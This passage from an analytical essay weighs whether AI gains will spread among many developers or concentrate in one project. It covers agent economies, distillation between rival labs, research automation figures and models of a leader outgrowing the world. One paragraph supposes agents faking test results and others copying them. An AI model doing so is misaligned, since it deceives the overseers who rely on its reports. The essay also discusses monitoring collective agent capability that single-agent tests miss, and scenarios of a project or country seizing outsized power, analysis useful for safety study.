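Drexler revisited his report in 2023 and admitted that language models had "diverged far from anything I'd anticipated". He had imagined specialized systems providing the specialized services, but a single language model could contain many abilities. He said this significantly, though not decisively, undercut his argument that general agents would be more complicated to build. He now thought such agents might be easier to achieve than he had supposed, and that developers would probably build them. But he maintained that the services model described the world well, writing that "generality facilitates specialization". Companies were using general models for bounded jobs such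 as summarizing documents and writing code, and adapting them to each job made them cheaper and more reliable.

That reply supports specialization in how people use AI. It gives much less reason to think that many independent producers will share in the improvements, because the specialized services may all depend on a general model that one company owns.

### Economies of agents

By 2025, developers were building agents on top of these models. These programs carry out multi-step tasks, use other software and message one another. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) suggested that general capability might first appear in a group of such agents, none of which is general on its own. They called this a "patchwork AGI".

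For example, a client might ask an agent for a study of a new market. The agent hires another to collect data, a third to analyze it and a fourth to check the result. If the study turns out to require knowledge of Brazilian tax law, the first agent looks for another that has that knowledge. The network can take on more kinds of work each time a new specialist joins, even if none of the existing agents improves. As Smith argued about human trades, a larger market makes narrower skills worth offering.

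Tomašev and colleagues described two ways of organizing the agents, which could exist side by side. Agents might form a unit with a common direction, such as a fully automated company, or follow their own incentives in a market where prices combine their information. A patchwork can therefore be one project or many. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) extends the idea to agents that are each already general. It includes the extreme case in which all the members are copies of one agent and exchange information very quickly. Such a network would be a single project with a division of labor inside it, as in Patel's automated firm.

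Another paper by Tomašev and colleagues, *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), warned that agents could trade at a scale and speed that people cannot oversee, which might destabilize the wider economy and increase inequality. The patchwork idea adds a problem for safety testing, because evaluators usually examine one model or agent at a time. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) therefore calls for monitoring that could detect general capability in a network as well as in a single system.

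*Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) models mathematically how such a capability could go unnoticed. In the model, a population of agents can shift abruptly into coordinated roles. An operator can cause this just by routing messages better or making communication less noisy. Tests of individual agents would not detect the shift, because the agents themselves have not changed. More capable agents can also sustain more distinct roles, whereas crude ones "sustain a coder and a reviewer, not an organization". This is close to Becker and Murphy's result that lower coordination costs make larger teams worthwhile. However, the abrupt shift is a property of the model, and nobody has yet shown that it occurs in real agent markets.

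### When dividing the work helps

Experiments with actual agents have had mixed results. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Yubin Kim and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team: agents that worked separately, agents that reported to a coordinator, agents that exchanged messages as equals, and a combination of the last two. They tested 180 combinations of model, arrangement and task, and gave teams and single agents the same tools and computing budget.

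On financial analysis, which splits easily into parallel parts, teams with a coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent. On planning tasks where each step depends on the previous one, every kind of team did worse, by 39% to 70%. Messages between agents used up part of a budget that a single agent could devote entirely to the problem. Mistakes also spread, most of all when agents worked separately and nobody checked their results. The benefits of teamwork shrank or disappeared once a single agent could complete about 45% of the tasks.

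That last result points the opposite way from the mathematical model, in which better agents support finer specialization. Both could be true if better agents handle today's tasks alone and form teams for harder ones, as Shah's moving boundary would suggest. One operator ran and paid for each team, so the experiments measure the gains from dividing work within a single organization, as in a pin factory. They don't show whether separate companies would gain by trading.

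### Many copies, few parties

An economy with millions of agents may have far fewer independent participants than it seems to. In the discussion under *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, one commenter argued that all the copies of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, should count as one AI in the sense that matters, since they had the same memories and largely the same values, and all changed together when the company updated the model. The essay's author replied that the copies did not plan together or act as a unit, and that different instructions could give them somewhat different values.

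Ownership also matters for the division of labor. Two companies that rent the same model still have separate customers, money and interests, and can trade with each other for the usual reasons. But both are exposed to the model's flaws, and its developer can raise the price or withdraw the model from both. Using a second copy to check the first is also a weaker safeguard than it looks. Another commenter recommended using a model from a different developer.

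Bad habits could also spread among agents. If one agent on a team fakes a test result and the coordinator accepts it, other agents that can see the exchange may fake their own results. If the agents are copies of one model, many of them may respond in the same way.

If that happens, a large team of agents will need costly checking even if its members' interests don't conflict, as Patel expected of copies with a common purpose. One project would then find it harder to replace the world's specialists with its own agents, though companies that buy work from other people's agents would also have to pay for checking.

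## What AI development shows about shared and local growth

When Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in 2008, no company was selling general AI models, so neither had much evidence about how improvements in AI would spread. Today's AI companies sell access to their models, publish some of what they learn and use their own models for research. Their experience gives some idea of how fast one project's gains reach others and how much a leading project can do on its own.

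### How the 2008 predictions fared

About fifteen years after the debate began, the essay *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* scored its predictions by comparing how much later events would have surprised a believer in each view. Hanson did slightly better, mainly on predictions about sharing and computing power.

Yudkowsky had expected AI projects to find it hard to pass knowledge or improvements to one another. Instead, most developers settled on neural networks, and largely on one design, the transformer. An improvement to the transformer may help with speech, images and text. Developers also reuse parts of trained networks for new tasks. They can sometimes merge two image generators that share a design and training data by averaging their weights, the numbers that a network learns in training.

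Two objections in the comments weaken the evidence in Hanson's favor. One reader pointed out that a language model can learn from another's outputs, but that nobody had a good way to transfer what a model has learned internally. Another noted that developers mostly retrain their systems and throw the old ones away, as Yudkowsky would have expected. Methods and data therefore move between projects much more easily than the contents of a trained model.

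Yudkowsky also underestimated how much computing power AI would take. He guessed in 2008 that a desktop computer of the time, or even one from 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a person's. But the computing power developers used for training doubled about every six months from 2012 to 2020. This roughly 65,000-fold increase puts a project in a basement at a severe disadvantage.

Yudkowsky did better on two other questions. Hanson thought Cyc, a huge database of facts that people entered by hand, was a promising route to AI, and that brain emulations were slightly more likely than other kinds of AI to arrive first. One commenter also credited Yudkowsky with expecting very general designs, and Hanson with expecting large, expensive projects that sell their output to the world. Such projects depend on customers and suppliers, as Hanson's argument requires, but they can grow far larger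 than anything in a basement.

### AlphaGo Zero

In 2017 the two men disagreed about what to conclude from AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that had learned to play the board game Go at a superhuman level by playing against itself, without studying any human games. Yudkowsky observed that people had built up their knowledge of Go over centuries, and that the program did better without it. He argued that if the need for accumulated content stopped newcomers from racing ahead, the program should not have reached that level in three days of training.

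Hanson considered this a very small piece of evidence, because he had always accepted that narrow tools could improve quickly without much content. He compared a Go program to one firm's product, which a single innovation may transform. A general AI's range of abilities would be more like a nation's economy, where any one innovation matters much less.

Go is also unusually easy to learn alone, since a program can play any number of games against itself and the rules settle who won. DeepMind's later program for the more complicated game StarCraft II began by learning from human players. Language models rely on people even more, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 on a significant fraction of everything people have written. Content has therefore mattered a great deal for the most general systems, which supports Hanson's view. But a company can train a model on much of that content in one run, and it doesn't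 have to share its later gains with everyone whose writing it used.

### Learning from a rival's answers

In late 2026 the strongest models on sale come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind. Followers can close part of such a gap through distillation, training one model on the answers of a stronger one. They don't need to know how the stronger model works inside, so distillation gets around much of the barrier Yudkowsky described between differently built minds.

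AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industry. In one case, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to further train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Distillation can also transfer knowledge of how to divide labor among agents: in a later project, researchers from the same university and the delivery company Meituan collected GPT-4o's plans for coordinating a team of programming agents and used them to teach a smaller model to organize such teams.

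Distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, and developers who use it still need advanced chips. People disagree about how much it has narrowed the gap. A US official told Reuters that Washington saw it as the main reason Chinese models had caught up as much as they had. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The Shanghai researchers warned that developers who relied on it too much could come to depend on other people's breakthroughs. Distillation helps a follower stay close to the leader but does little to help it move ahead.

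A lag of a few months also matters more when progress is faster. Suppose a follower is six months behind the leader. If capability doubles once a year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If it doubles every two weeks, the leader is thirteen doublings ahead, or about 8,000 times as capable. Leakage would have to speed up about as much as the research does to limit a leader's advantage during an intelligence explosion.

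### Secrets and unreleased models

Companies can also slow leakage deliberately. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently believes its rivals could use what it has learned, which fits Hanson's view of how well improvements transfer, but it also expects to keep some of it secret.

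Companies also keep some of their strongest models internal. In October 2026 OpenAI published mathematical results from an internal model, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Competitors could study the published proofs but could not ask the model their own questions and train on its answers.

A company may reveal more than it intends just by announcing a result. Forethought believed OpenAI made systems like o1 much easier to reproduce when it announced the model with a graph of how its performance varied with the computing power it used to answer. Other developers could see from the graph that the approach worked and was worth trying.

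Secrecy is expensive if it means giving up sales. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reported that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. More revenue lets a company buy more computing power, so one that stopped selling its models to prevent distillation would fall behind in computing power. But a company can sell one model while using a stronger one internally, which preserves much of its income and delays rivals from copying the stronger model. The choice between trade and isolation is therefore less stark than in Hanson's argument.

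### Research that agents do

A project gains most from keeping its best models to itself if they can do its research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's coding agents, working without human help, completed 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported that between August and mid-October the agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

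These success rates cover only tasks that researchers chose to delegate, so they don't measure the share of all research that agents do. If researchers delegated half of their two-to-four-hour tasks, agents with a 46% success rate would complete 23% of all tasks of that length. OpenAI also cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so part of the rise since March might come from people choosing more suitable tasks. A company could also automate many three-hour tasks while still relying on people to decide which problems to work on.

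In interviews, OpenAI's researchers criticized the agents' judgment. They credited people with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. Each researcher's agents together ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day. That looks like a small version of Smith's pin workshop, with one person directing several workers, although running time is weak evidence of the quality of the work.

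All that output needs checking. OpenAI withdrew three of its mathematical manuscripts the day after releasing them because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. It revised fourteen others the same day. If agents produce new results faster than anyone can check them, checking may limit the pace of research.

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" meant completing most of a task from a broad instruction, under human supervision. Anthropic weighted tasks by how long people would take to do them, and relied partly on Claude's own ratings. If that 26% took no time and nothing else changed, the remaining 74% would limit the speedup to about 1.35 times, just as the inputs a project still has to buy limit its savings.

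METR's estimate of the actual speedup was higher. It found that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before on well-specified tasks (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Both figures can be right, because AI may also speed up the work that people lead and run experiments they would not have had time for. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). But when METR included models from all developers, it estimated that they were improving only 1.4 times as fast as before. It suggested that the figures for Anthropic's earlier models might have been too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

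At 1.9 times the old rate, Anthropic would gain almost eleven months of progress a year on a rival that had not sped up. But OpenAI also has capable research agents, and both companies sell agents to other developers. So far, automated research has helped at least two competitors at the same time, which limits how far either can pull ahead.

### Chips and better algorithms

A project that automated all of its research would still need chips to run it on. Forethought noted that making advanced chips takes many steps in different countries, and that no country could do all of them alone without a severe loss of output at first. The United States, for example, would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about building chipmaking machines. An AI company is much further from self-sufficiency than the United States is.

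Governments can also restrict the supply of chips. In November 2026 the US government said it would tighten its limits on China's access to advanced chips from Nvidia and similar companies, AsiaOne reported. Distillation may weaken such limits, since it lets Chinese developers draw on capabilities that American companies built with their own chips. But a project that buys chips abroad can still lose its supplier for reasons unrelated to the quality of its research.

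OpenAI's researchers valued a given share of their team's computing power more than the same share of its staff. In answer to a hypothetical survey question, the median researcher said they would give up either 30% of the computing power or 40% of the staff to keep the best coding agents.

Better algorithms reduce this dependence because they get more from the chips a company already has. One commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* thought developers were coming close to matching older models with new ones a tenth of the size, trained with a tenth of the computing power. The commenter counted this as a big win for Yudkowsky, who had expected algorithms to matter most.

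Outsiders find it hard to tell how much of a company's progress comes from algorithms and how much from computing power. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of a jump in capability by Anthropic's Claude Mythos, speculated that the model took about 10²⁷ operations to train. That guess, based on Anthropic's overall supply of computing power, roughly fits the industry's long-term trend but might be unusually high for an Anthropic model. If so, later models may improve more slowly once the company's computing power returns to its trend.

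An AI company's lead in algorithms can disappear quickly, because employees who change jobs take their knowledge with them, and a rival that learns of a better algorithm can start using it almost immediately. A lead in chips is harder to copy, but the company has to keep buying from suppliers who can also sell to its rivals.

### When a lead grows by itself

If a leader did get well ahead, the lead might start to grow by itself. Forethought argued that once AI and robots can do all kinds of work, an economy can turn its output into more workers, who produce more output. Bigger economies would then grow faster. In a simple version of the model, an isolated economy of size *Y* grows at a rate proportional to its own size:

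*dY*/*dt* = *kY*², so *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is the starting size and *k* sets the pace. Take two parties of sizes 2 and 1, with *k* = 1. By time 0.4 the larger has reached 2 / (1 − 0.8) = 10 and the smaller 1 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.67. The ratio between them has risen from 2 to 6.

Now suppose they share their improvements, so that each grows at a rate equal to their combined size. The ratio stays at 2. Both also grow faster than they would alone: by time 0.2 they have reached 5 and 2.5, compared with about 3.33 and 1.25 in isolation. The larger party therefore gets richer by sharing, but increases its lead only by refusing to share. (The formula cannot hold for long. It gives an infinite size at time 1/3 if they share, and at time 1/2 for the larger party alone, so physical limits would have to intervene earlier.)

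The same feedback works against a small project. If a project of size 1 isolated itself from a trading world of size 10,000, the world would grow 10,000 times as fast, so the project would first need some other advantage, such as AI that nobody else has.

Forethought thought a country might be able to outgrow the rest of the world. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take the United States from about 25% to about 70%. It could then stop trading with other countries. Even if that cut everyone's output to a third, each side's share would stay the same, and the United States could outgrow the rest from there. Just threatening to stop might get it favorable terms of trade, or it could withdraw gradually.

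Forethought found copying the most convincing objection. AI would be most valuable in combination with workers, factories and raw materials, and most of those are outside the United States. For example, American AI systems might teach German workers to build advanced robots in German factories, and the robots would then be in Germany. A company with a monopoly on the best AI could charge enough to keep most of the gains, but competing companies would have to leave more of them to customers. Forethought concluded that a leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

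Countries that formed a bloc for this purpose would also have reason to distrust one another. If 51 of 100 equal parties joined and outgrew the other 49, 26 of the 51 could then do the same to the other 25. Countries that foresaw this might prefer not to form the bloc. A single project does not face this problem, because it has a single leadership.

It would also be easier for one company to refuse trades that helped its rivals catch up than for a country full of competing businesses. But the company would have to build up its physical capital before it lost its monopoly on the best AI. Forethought originally estimated that this capital would double about once a year soon after AI could match people at all tasks. At that pace, the nine doublings that its trillion-dollar company needs would take nine years, not nine months. Forethought later came to see faster doubling as more plausible, because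 the company might first go through a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI improves its own software far beyond human level. The company could do that on chips it already owned, and would depend on the rest of the world again only when it started to build. By then it would have far better AI to build with, though its government would have strong national security reasons to stop a private company from gaining so much industrial power.
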